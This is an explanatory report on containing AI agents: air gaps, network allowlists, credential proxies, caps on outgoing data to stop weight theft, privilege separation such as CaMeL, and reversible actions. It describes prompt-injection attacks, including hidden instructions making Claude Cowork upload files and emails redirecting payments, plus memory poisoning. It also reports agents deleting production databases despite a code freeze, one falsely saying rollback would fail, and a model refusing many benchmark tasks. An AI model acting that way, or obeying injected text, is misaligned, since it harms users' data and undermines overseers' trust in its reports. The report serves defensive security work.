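### Disconnecting the machine

An air-gapped computer has no connection to outside networks, so keeping network traffic in doesn't depend on a filter working correctly. But the people who carry data in and out, and the drives they use, have to be trustworthy.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, which often have air gaps. In an interview for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), she discussed a test environment that OpenAI had described as highly isolated. She pointed out that it was not truly sealed off, because it had access to an internal service for downloading software. She called sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and said that nuclear plants and big technology companies have very different ideas of what is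 safe.

She is right about the word "isolated", but nuclear plants are only partly comparable. A plant's control system does much the same job for decades, whereas a coding agent constantly needs new packages and documentation. It also needs its model, and most companies use frontier models over the internet, so they can't air-gap an agent that depends on one.

A company testing its own model can run it on disconnected machines and copy in software it has already checked. The main drawback would be delay, because someone would have to anticipate or fetch every package the test needs. No measurements of that delay seem to have been published, but it might well be tolerable for a short test of a dangerous ability.

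### New code and lost visibility

A wall made of reliable parts can still fail where a company joins them together. Anthropic reports that gVisor, the hypervisors and Linux's system-call filter have all held up in its products, but a network proxy it wrote itself let data leave by a permitted route. Claude Code's start-up check had a similar weakness. Rashidi lists two flaws, both since repaired, in which the program acted on a project's contents before the user had said whether to trust the project. Anthropic's fix was to make the program wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings.

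Standard components have an advantage because skilled attackers have been testing them for years, while often only the developers have looked closely at a new one. Standard components can still be flawed, as the seven container flaws show, but their advantage counts against elaborate designs, including some of the best ones. Airlock adds about 12,600 lines of code. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox with about 25,600 lines, in which automated tests with malformed input found nine faults. Ghosh has fixed them all, but a design this new probably has others. A company with limited time for security reviews should spend most of it on the code it wrote itself.

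Strong walls also keep out the customer's own security tools. Many companies install software on employees' computers that monitors running programs and flags suspicious behavior. This software detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single program and can't monitor what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. A customer whose compliance rules require live monitoring might have to choose a weaker wall or do without the product.

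One solution is to put a monitor inside each virtual machine. Moore and Zenla's product, Edera, does this with a small program that reports what happens in the machine, and the host shuts the machine down if anyone disables the program. An intruder with full control of the machine could presumably leave the program running but make it send false reports, so Edera also measures processor use, memory use and network traffic from outside.

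Tracekit Box records what crosses the wall. It runs each job in a Firecracker virtual machine with no network card, so every connection and every finished code change has to pass through a program on the host. A separate component on the host, which the agent can't reach, approves or refuses each item and signs a record of the decision. But Ghosh notes that the system doesn't record each program the agent starts inside the machine. After an incident, an investigator could see which sites the agent contacted and which files it tried to change, but might not be able to tell what led it to do so. The company would also need monitoring inside the machine to find out, and would have to trust those reports less than the signed record.

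## Controlling network access and credentials

Even a well-isolated agent has to reach its model, and many tasks also require access to a website, a database or an email account. Data can leave through any of these connections, and an attacker who takes over the agent can use any login it holds.

### Refusing connections by default

The safest starting point is a sandbox with no network access. Engineers then add the few destinations the task requires to an allowlist. In a typical design, the sandbox can connect only to a proxy, a program that receives the agent's requests and makes the outside connections for it. The proxy refuses requests to any destination that isn't on the allowlist.

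This default would have stopped the leak in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, because nobody would have put the receiving address on an allowlist. Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to that outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment (on outgoing traffic or files) work when the harmful instruction comes from the user.

Either limit would have been enough in this case, but having both is safer. For example, if a Claude Code user opens the network to install software, only a limit on files still protects the credentials.

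Someone also has to check that the default is in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems from another company's test environment. The models had been told they had no internet access, but somebody had left it open by mistake. Anthropic now asks outside testers to allow connections only to the model's API (the interface programs use to access the model) and to verify this before every evaluation. It has also set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless someone permits it.

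A filter also has to cover every channel the agent can use, because restricting some channels achieves little if another is open. Of the four OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, OpenClaw and Nanobot had no network filtering, and IronClaw applied an allowlist only to some of its tools. Only NemoClaw, from the chip company Nvidia, filtered all of web browsing, messaging, email, shell commands and extensions.

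Filtering by address cannot distinguish an agent's message to a colleague from one to a stranger, because a messaging service uses the same servers for both. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend also filtering by the accounts the agent contacts.

### What an allowlist entry permits

Anthropic learned of the same weakness in Claude Cowork when an outsider reported it. Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, because the product can't function without it. But that address also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic customer's account, so hidden instructions in a document could make Claude send the user's files to somebody else's account. The virtual machine's isolation worked as designed, but the proxy let the files through because it checked only the destination, which was on the list.

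Anthropic now regards each entry on the allowlist as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations.

To fix the problem, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to the API. The proxy passes only requests that carry a token issued to that machine for that session, so a request with another account's key fails. It also blocks request options that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

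The check runs in the same virtual machine as the agent's code, so it depends on the protections inside that machine. Airlock, the design by Abdollahi and colleagues described in the previous section, puts the proxy in a separate machine that the agent can't control. But a better-protected proxy wouldn't have prevented the Cowork leak if its rule had still specified only an address.

The rule itself has to be narrower. For a coding assistant, it might look like this:

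| Entry | Why the agent needs it | What else it permits | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's API | To reach its model | Uploading files to other accounts | Only requests with this session's token |
| A code-sharing site | To download the project | Publishing code to anyone | Downloads from this project only |
| A messaging service | To tell the team when it finishes | Messages to any user | One named channel |

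Narrow rules take more work to write and enforce. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that checks more than the address has to decrypt each request, read it and encrypt it again. Whoever writes the rules also has to know what each service can do and keep up as services change. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after a customer has approved it, and advises trying unreviewed tools on fake data first.

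Logs are a poor substitute for narrow access rules. Anthropic points out that when a misled agent sends data through a permitted service, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A proxy can also hold the agent's credentials. Airlock does this with OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents under restrictions. The user gives the credentials to the supervising program that enforces the policy, and the agent sends its requests without them. The supervisor adds a credential only to requests it has approved, so the agent can use the account without seeing the password.

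This also limits the damage if the network controls fail. In Airlock, an agent that reached the internet without going through the supervisor would have none of the user's credentials.

Goel tested a simpler version of the idea on the GPT-5.1 agent from his earlier experiment. When he left secrets in the settings that every program in the environment could read, they leaked in all ten runs. After he removed them, they leaked in none, and the agent still completed every task. Filtering suspicious instructions out of files only reduced leaks from nine runs in ten to five. Ten runs without a leak are weak evidence by themselves, since the true leak rate could still be as high as about 26%. Secrets can also reach an agent indirectly, for example in an error log.

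A credential proxy prevents theft better than it prevents misuse. An agent that has never seen the database password can still delete records through the proxy if the policy permits deletions. Still, the agent can use the proxy only from inside the sandbox and only for requests the policy allows, whereas a stolen password works for anyone, from anywhere, until somebody changes it. The drawback is that the proxy becomes part of the trusted computing base. It holds all the credentials, so an attacker who takes it over gets them all.

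### Tokens for a single task

Engineers can reduce that risk by replacing passwords with tokens that give access only to what the task requires and soon expire. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store. The virtual machine gets a single-session token that has fewer rights than the user and can be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

An expiry time gives only limited protection. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that staff with privileged access to its cloud systems must prove their identity again every hour, which limits the use of a stolen login. But a program can easily copy a customer database within an hour, so a token needs a narrow scope as well, such as read access to one table. Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources that come from outside approved networks, even if the credential is valid. This is meant to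 make a stolen token useless on a thief's own computer.

Anthropic's most valuable files are its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get another person's approval. The permission expires automatically.

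The system that issues tokens has to be secure too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the report of that name, reports that contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers got hold of an API key by exploiting a flaw in a platform for collecting data. For about two weeks, this let them use Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. A key that expired after an hour might not have helped much, because the contractors could perhaps have used the same flaw to get another.

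Long jobs create a similar difficulty because an agent that works overnight needs its token renewed many times. If the renewal is automatic, the token effectively lasts as long as the job, but it still stops working soon afterward, unlike a password that someone forgot to revoke.

### Whose identity the agent uses

A token also identifies who is making the request. An agent can act under its user's identity, with that person's permissions, or have its own account. Anthropic considers it an open question which approach to use and suggests the answer may be a blend of the two.

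The main advantage of borrowing the user's identity is that the agent can't open anything the user couldn't. A company-wide assistant with its own broad account has no such limit, so Goel suggests "on-behalf-of" tokens, which pass the user's authority to another service without exceeding it and keep a record for auditors. These tokens require extra infrastructure and can interrupt work when their permissions are too narrow.

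A user's permissions are usually much too broad for any one task. A senior engineer may be able to delete the company's live database, and an agent that uses the engineer's login to correct a spelling mistake could delete it too. The logs wouldn't show which of them had done it, and the company couldn't lock out the agent without locking out the engineer. Giving the agent its own account avoids these problems. It also suits an agent that runs on a schedule or serves a whole team, since there may be no single user whose login it could use.

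One way to combine the two is to allow the agent only what both its user and its own account may do. Suppose the engineer can edit every project and delete the database, while the agent's account can edit code but has no access to databases. The agent could then edit any project for the engineer, but for a colleague with access to one project, it could edit only that project. It could not delete the database for either of them.

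This seems the best default when one person gives the agent one task, but shared work is harder. If five people with different permissions question an agent in the same chat, the cautious rule is to let it use only information that all five may see, which could leave it with very little to work with.

Other companies' services would also need to recognise agents. If Anthropic's servers had been able to identify a Cowork request, they could have checked which account it was allowed to use. Anthropic has called for common identity standards, and the US standards agency NIST has a project on the identity and authorisation of agents. For now, the company running an agent has to enforce most of these distinctions itself.

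### Capping how much data can leave

Companies can also limit the total amount of data that leaves a data centre, regardless of sender or destination. This works best for protecting very large files, and a frontier model's weights are among the largest files a company has. Ryan Greenblatt proposed such a limit in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), arguing that the weights' size might make them much easier to secure than emails or source code. If the only connection out of the data centre is slow enough, even a thief who controls every computer inside needs a long time to get the weights out.

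The minimum time is the size of the file divided by the daily cap:

| Daily cap | One-terabyte file | Five-terabyte file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 days | 5,000 days |
| 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 50 days |
| 1,000 gigabytes (1 terabyte) | 1 day | 5 days |

Without a cap, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry one terabyte in about 13 minutes, probably before anyone could react. A cap that stretches the transfer to ten days gives a security team a reasonable chance to notice the theft and stop it. If the transfer took 1,000 days, the company would probably have replaced the model several times by the time it finished. The cap has to apply to everything leaving the site, because 1,000 machines limited to 1 gigabyte a day each could together send out a terabyte a day.

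Anthropic announced the first version of its cap on outgoing data in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3, the stronger protections it introduced in case its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It called the cap preliminary and more experimental than its other new security measures. Setting up the cap had already required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually be so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the model weights before someone noticed. Anthropic's report gives no figure for the cap, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would delay a thief.

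Later accounts are more modest. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the caps made stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the caps were still among the ten main controls on the weights. The company had blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six. Its protections are also not designed to stop the most capable attackers, such as governments that target the company specifically.

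#### When normal traffic is too heavy

A company can't set the cap below the amount of data it has to send its customers. *Text compression can help secure model weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model's weights take up the same amount. A cap just high enough to serve customers would then allow the weights to leave in about a day. A commenter on the post used public figures on traffic and model size to estimate 1–10 terabytes for both the weights and the daily text from one data centre. Both estimates are guesses by outsiders, but they suggest that the weights and a day's text are similar in size.

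If a company caps the data leaving its network each day, a thief who used the whole allowance would cut off customers and soon be noticed. To stay hidden, the thief could use only the spare capacity. If normal traffic is 1 terabyte a day and the cap is 1.2 terabytes to allow for busy periods, about 200 gigabytes a day are spare, and copying out a one-terabyte file takes five days. The delay helps only if someone is watching the traffic and can act within those five days.

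A low cap is therefore impractical wherever a day's legitimate traffic is close to or larger than the size of the weights. This is likely for servers that answer millions of customers, especially if they send images or video. A low cap may be practical for a cluster that only trains models, since it rarely needs to send much data out. But the company still occasionally has to copy the finished weights to the servers that will run the model, which requires an exception to the cap that a thief could also try to use.

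#### Shrinking the traffic

Text compresses much better than weights do, so a company could compress its answers before they leave and lower the cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. In the most practical method, a small language model on each side of the boundary predicts the next word of the answer. Likely words take very little space, and the receiving side uses the same predictions to recover the exact text.

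Compressing the text with small models adapted to each subject shrank it to roughly a tenth of its size. One terabyte of daily traffic would become 100 gigabytes, so copying the weights out would take ten days instead of one. Asking the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible before compression reduced maths and coding answers to about 3% of their original size, which would extend the time to about 33 days. However, rewriting would change the wording, and the company would have to run additional models on its customers' traffic.

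The most extreme method sends only ten bits out across the boundary. A small model outside drafts an answer, asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions, and uses the replies to revise the draft. This closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests but only 7–38% on harder ones. On several of the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain on those tests came from extra thinking time. The researchers don't consider the method ready for use.

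Complete isolation would go further than any cap, and in 2025 Anthropic described its caps as a step towards it. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow down work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

Caps on outgoing data do little to stop small files from leaving. A company may adapt a public model to its own work by training an add-on of only 10–200 megabytes. A team of about 20 people sends out around 0.7 gigabytes a day, according to an estimate in the compression research, and a cap at that level would let the add-on out in 20 minutes to seven hours. Passwords are smaller still. If each is 100 bytes, ten million could leave in a day under a cap of 1 gigabyte.

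## Dividing the work into compartments

Network rules and credential proxies limit what an agent as a whole can do. Within those limits, the same model may read strangers' emails and make payments, so anyone who deceives it gains all of its access. Engineers can reduce this risk by splitting the agent into parts and giving very little power to the part that reads untrusted material.

### Privilege separation in OpenSSH and Chrome

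Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to remote computers. Its server has to process data from strangers before verifying their identity, but it also needs full control of the machine to log people in. When one program did both jobs, a bug in the code that read network data could give a stranger that control.

In Slashdot's *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety*, the programmer Niels Provos announced in 2002 a version of OpenSSH that splits the server into two processes. An unprivileged process handles all the network data, while a privileged one monitors that process and decides whether the login has succeeded. According to OpenSSH's documentation, the unprivileged process works in an empty directory until the login is complete, under an account that no other service should use. An attacker who takes over the process finds almost nothing there to read or change.

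Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) reported in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* that splitting OpenSSH into two processes reduced the amount of code running with special privilege. The split also stopped flaws in earlier versions from doing damage, including some that nobody knew about when the team built it. That is good evidence for the approach, because the designers could not have tailored their work to those unknown flaws. The main drawback was probably the extra work for programmers, who had to sort out which operations needed privilege and define how the two processes would communicate. OpenSSH's developers later made the separation mandatory, which suggests that it caused users little trouble.

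Google's Chrome browser already used several processes, but pages from different websites could share one. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, explain that an attacker who took over a shared process might reach private data from another site. Spectre, a weakness in processors, increased the danger because it could expose a process's memory even if Chrome had no bugs. Google therefore gave each site its own process, and this separation has been on by default for all sites on desktop computers since Chrome 67 (Chromium, *Site Isolation*).

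Isolating sites in separate processes uses more memory, which is scarcer on phones. So on Android, Google isolated only sites where users log in with a password, and only on devices with at least 2 GB of memory, Computerworld reported. Less sensitive sites continued to share processes.

### Ships, secrets and AI models

Ships have watertight bulkheads so that a hole in the hull floods only one section. Dividing secrets into compartments similarly limits what one informer can reveal. Both comparisons fit OpenSSH well, but AI agents differ from ships and spies in ways that make compartments less effective at containing them.

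Sealing an agent's compartments completely would make it less useful, because its usefulness comes largely from combining information. Every piece of context the compartments share requires an opening between them. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) point out in *IsolateGPT* that apps connected to a language model often need to know what other apps can do, what the user said earlier, and personal details the user gave for another purpose. Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight, for example, may expect it to remember their passport number and preferred class.

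Compartments that hold AI agents also differ from those that hold ordinary programs, because any text a model reads can act as an instruction. A summary passed between two agents may therefore carry an attack along with the facts. Ordinary programs can reduce this danger by exchanging messages in a fixed format, but agents often communicate in everyday language.

A secret service puts different people in different compartments, while the parts of an AI system are often copies of the same model. A message that deceives one copy will probably deceive the next, so a second copy is a poor check on the first one's judgment. Compartments can still limit what each copy can reach.

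### An agent that reads email and pays bills

Suppose a small firm gives an assistant access to its inbox and bank account, and an employee types "Pay this month's electricity bill." In the usual, undivided design, the agent works like this:

1. The model receives the request and a list of tools for searching email, reading it and sending payments.
2. It searches the inbox, and the surrounding software adds the matching emails to the text in front of the model.
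3. The model reads the request and the emails together and decides what to do next.
4. It calls the payment tool with the account number and amount it has found.

The weakness is in step 3. If an email contains an instruction to pay somebody else, the system relies entirely on the model to distinguish it from the employee's instructions.

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed an alternative called the dual-LLM pattern (LLM stands for large language model), which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* One model plans the work and never sees untrusted text. Another reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The same payment would then go as follows:

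1. The planner sees only the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a complete plan: find the electricity company's latest email, extract the account number and amount, and make one payment.
2. An ordinary program carries out the plan. It fetches the email and gives it to the reader.
3. The reader returns an account number and an amount, which the program stores without showing them to the planner.
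4. The program puts the two values into the payment command and runs it once.

An instruction in the email can't add a step, because the reader has no way to make a payment and the planner never sees the email. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a similar case in which an agent that obeys the hidden instruction pays the attacker and then the bill. If the agent follows the plan instead, it pays at most once, because the plan contains only one payment command.

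That one payment may still go to the wrong account, because the reader is as easy to deceive as the undivided agent was, and a forged bill could supply the attacker's account number. Untrusted text can also influence any choice that the plan leaves open. If the plan is to pay today when the bill is overdue and otherwise wait, whoever wrote the email can control when the firm pays by changing the due date.

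In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimated how much of the problem the split solves. They used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents do office work while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a task and an attack, the attack needed an action that the plan for the task would never include, so planning in advance generally defeats it. In the other 47, the plan already included whatever the attacker needed, so the data must be checked as well as the sequence of actions.

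### Labels that follow the data

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025, which adds this check to the dual-LLM pattern. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

In CaMeL, the planner writes its plan as a Python program. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. The labels carry over into anything the program calculates from those values. For example, if the program adds a late fee to an amount from an email, the total is still labelled as coming from an email. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

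For the bill-paying agent, the policy could allow an email to supply the amount, up to a limit, but require the account number to come from the firm's list of approved suppliers. A forged bill would fail because its account number has the wrong label. A genuine bill from a new supplier would also fail, and the employee would have to approve it, but the request would show a named payee and an amount, which an office worker can judge more easily than a shell command.

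#### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in October 2026 on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. They set no security policies, so the results show the effect of separating the planner from the reader:

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
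| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 87% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 28% | 13% |

The task figures are for runs without attacks. The Fable 5 figures exclude 52 of the 97 tasks, which the model refused, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most security, but the number of tasks they completed fell by nearly half or more. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this test adding it lowered task completion by 13 percentage points with no measurable security benefit. But the benchmark uses fixed attacks, and real attackers adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which adaptive attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every frontier model tested. CaMeL could still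 help a strong model, because a hidden instruction can't add steps to the plan, however persuasive it is.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to write its program before seeing the data. If the electricity company's email says that the bill is on its website, an ordinary agent can look there, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner included that step in the program. The planner also needs the format of each tool's output in advance. CaMeL is slower too, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

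Turning on CaMeL's security policies further reduces the number of tasks it completes. Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks with two models. Without policies, it completed 67% of tasks with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5, but with policies it completed 37.5% with either model. Five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded without policies, compared with none of 588 with them. The completion percentages are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks, but a drop of nearly half with both models is hard to dismiss.

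*SecureClaw* (2026) gives an even lower figure for all of AgentDojo. An adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59. CaMeL may have completed fewer tasks because of the adaptation, and a team testing a competitor's system has less reason to tune it well.

#### What labels can't decide

Strict policies block so much work because many ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, require untrusted information to influence an action. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that permits this through "endorsement", an explicit step in the plan that accepts an untrusted value for a sensitive use. The planner has to write this step before it receives the data, and an auditor can find the step afterwards.

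With its checks always on, Randori used GPT-5.2 to complete 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the task was to read a file and make the payment described in it, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the checks blocked this attack but also blocked legitimate payments based on a file. With Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsement reduced the number of completed runs from 36 to 30 out of 48.

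CaMeL's threat model already excluded this sort of payment. A label can show which file an account number came from, but not whether that file can be trusted, so approved payees, spending caps and human checks on large payments are still necessary.

Labels are also only as reliable as the software that tracks them. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking missed some cases in which a secret affects a value without being copied into it, and did not cover its mechanism for retrying failed programs. They wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that its labels follow data through any program it runs. The proof does not cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes, and endorsement deliberately relaxes the rules. The proof also assumes that developers label the original sources correctly and put checks on the dangerous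 tools.

### Separating apps

IsolateGPT, the design by Wu and colleagues, separates apps that come from different developers. In an undivided assistant, one model reads the instructions of every installed app. If a user asks for the cheapest taxi, one taxi app could include an instruction to inflate a competitor's fare. Apps can also interfere with each other by accident. A fiction-writing app might include an instruction to be imaginative, and the model might still follow it when the user asks a medical app about their symptoms.

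IsolateGPT gives each app its own instance of the model and its own working environment. A central program, the hub, sends each request to the right app and supplies the context it needs. Apps can work together only through the hub, using requests in a set format and with the user's permission.

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with an undivided assistant they built for the comparison. Both handled the same benchmark requests, and IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer on 75.73% of them. The usual summary of "under 30%" leaves out the remaining quarter, where the added time was greater.

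IsolateGPT avoids CaMeL's large loss of completed tasks because it separates apps from one another, while each app's model can still read untrusted material and then use that app's tools. If the firm's email and banking were separate apps, a malicious email could mislead the email app, but that app could reach the bank only through the hub and with the user's permission. The separation wouldn't help if one accounting app did both jobs.

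### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that developers can apply before they write any code. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

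An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Meta accepts human approval or another reliable check as supervision.

The bill-paying agent has all three properties. The firm could let it read only emails from approved suppliers, although an attacker might take over a supplier's account. The firm could also have the agent prepare payments for an employee to confirm. Removing access to the bank account would be safest, but then the agent couldn't pay anything. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, an agent could research a question on the internet, then lose its outside connection before opening internal systems.

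The rule helps identify dangerous combinations, but it doesn't measure how much damage each one can do. It treats an agent with a $50 budget the same as one with a $5 million budget. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that users may confirm a warning without reading it. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests, so a design that relies on confirmation also needs a spending limit.

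### Memory that outlasts a session

Meta's Rule of Two applies to each session separately, and persistent memory weakens the boundary between sessions. Suppose the assistant reads a stranger's email on Monday and saves the "new" account number it gives for the electricity company. On Friday, in a session with no access to email, the assistant uses that number to pay the bill. Each session could comply with the rule, but together they let the stranger redirect the payment.

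Anthropic calls this risk memory poisoning and expects it to grow, because agents are keeping more information between sessions, including saved preferences, project instructions and the working files of scheduled agents. A malicious instruction in any of these is loaded again each time the agent starts. Anthropic expects companies will need to check this material with classifiers at the start of a session, but classifiers will miss some malicious instructions.

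Tracing the source of a saved note is difficult because models rephrase what they read. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Wen (2026) argues that searching for copied text is not enough. Wen's system, NeuroTaint, examines records of an agent's work for similarities in meaning and for signs that untrusted material caused a later action. In a test with 400 scenarios, it traced these connections much better than an existing label-based method. Because it examines the records afterwards, it could help the firm find out why a payment went wrong but could not have stopped the payment.

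*SPA* (2026) describes a design that also applies planning and labels to stored data. A plan can retrieve a saved item, but only a reader without tools interprets its contents. The planner, using only trusted information, also writes a description of what each result should contain. A later plan could presumably use that description to choose the right item without seeing its contents. If Monday's note kept its label, the payment policy could block the account number on Friday.

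### Trust between agents

An agent may also trust information it shouldn't because another agent passed it on. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents and protected each one with CaMeL. The coordinating agent included text from a database in its instructions to a messaging agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. Each agent followed its own rules, but the system as a whole did not separate instructions from data.

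Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data and users can make a reasonably wide range of requests. Anthropic warns of the same danger with sub-agents, which do part of a job for a main agent. A sub-agent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted text and returning only structured facts, but the main agent may then trust those facts too much because they seem to come from within its own system.

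The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' design, multi-CaMeL, the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Information that does must go through a separate data channel, where it keeps its labels and the receiving planner can't read it. In their tests, no attacks succeeded, while an average of 0.2% did when CaMeL protected each agent separately.

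The additional restriction lowered the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed from 73% to 66%, while Fable 5 stayed at 84%. The design also assumes that each agent takes orders from only one other agent. Agents that share a memory or exchange messages as equals would need further rules.

### What widely used agents do

In 2026, Li and colleagues tested the best-known agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that none had adopted these internal divisions. All three had sandboxes or approval prompts around the agent, but none had a second privilege level inside it for untrusted data. Their sub-agents inherited the parent's permissions, so dividing a job among them didn't reduce what a deceived sub-agent could do. All three also resumed sessions from saved records without verifying that the records were genuine.

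Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw share a basic design in which one model reads both trusted and untrusted text. They share it even though IronClaw's developers made security a main goal and NemoClaw runs its agent inside a restrictive wrapper.

Anthropic's published account of its products describes filtering rather than a strict division. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that enforce rules on file and network access. The proxies can also have a small model inspect a tool's results before the main model reads them. This inspection removes some malicious text, but the main model still reads whatever gets through and can act on it.

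These studies don't cover every product. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers could divide the work without customers noticing. Losing flexibility is probably a large obstacle for coding agents, because a programmer's next step often depends on the last error message. Bill payment is more predictable, and a wrong payment usually does more harm than an unfinished task, so strict division makes more sense there.

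## Making actions reversible and stopping the system

Sandboxes, allowlists and compartments restrict what an agent can reach. A company can also limit how long damage lasts by making the agent's actions reversible, or stop the agent before it does much more damage. These measures matter most for access the agent needs. An agent that maintains a database, for example, has to be able to change it.

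### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted the production database, which held live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, or return to an earlier saved state, wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually.

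SaaStr's account shows which protections were missing. The agent was experimenting on the same database that held the live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters. Users also had no way to discuss plans with the agent without letting it make changes. Replit had a rollback function, but the agent couldn't read the documentation for it, and SaaStr nearly lost the data because the agent gave a false answer about it. People need to know how to restore a system without asking the agent that damaged it.

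Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and production, easier rollback and a planning-only mode. Replit now blocks the agent from modifying the production database and gives it a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure go live only when the user publishes the app. Before that, Replit flags any changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and asks for approval. Replit can recover a production database for seven days after a user removes it.

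The separation is the most valuable of these changes, because it works whatever the agent does. But it doesn't protect against a careless approval. If a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, its data is lost. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* also warns that an ordinary rollback leaves the development database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and that the production database must be restored separately.

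### Delayed deletion and protected backups

A similar accident in April 2026 involved Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

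Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but its API, which agents used, carried them out immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for the API.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the founder of PocketOS also complained that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which is that the company also kept disaster backups at another site and that the customer's own backups only looked unavailable. Railway recovered the data and now delays the deletion of backups too.

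In either version of events, one command affected both the data and the customer's backups. It is safer to keep the backups in an account for which the agent has no credentials, on storage where copies can't be deleted before a set date. The company would still lose whatever changed after the last copy, which could be a full day's orders if backups run nightly. It also needs older copies, because an agent might corrupt records for weeks before anyone notices, and by then the recent backups would contain the same errors.

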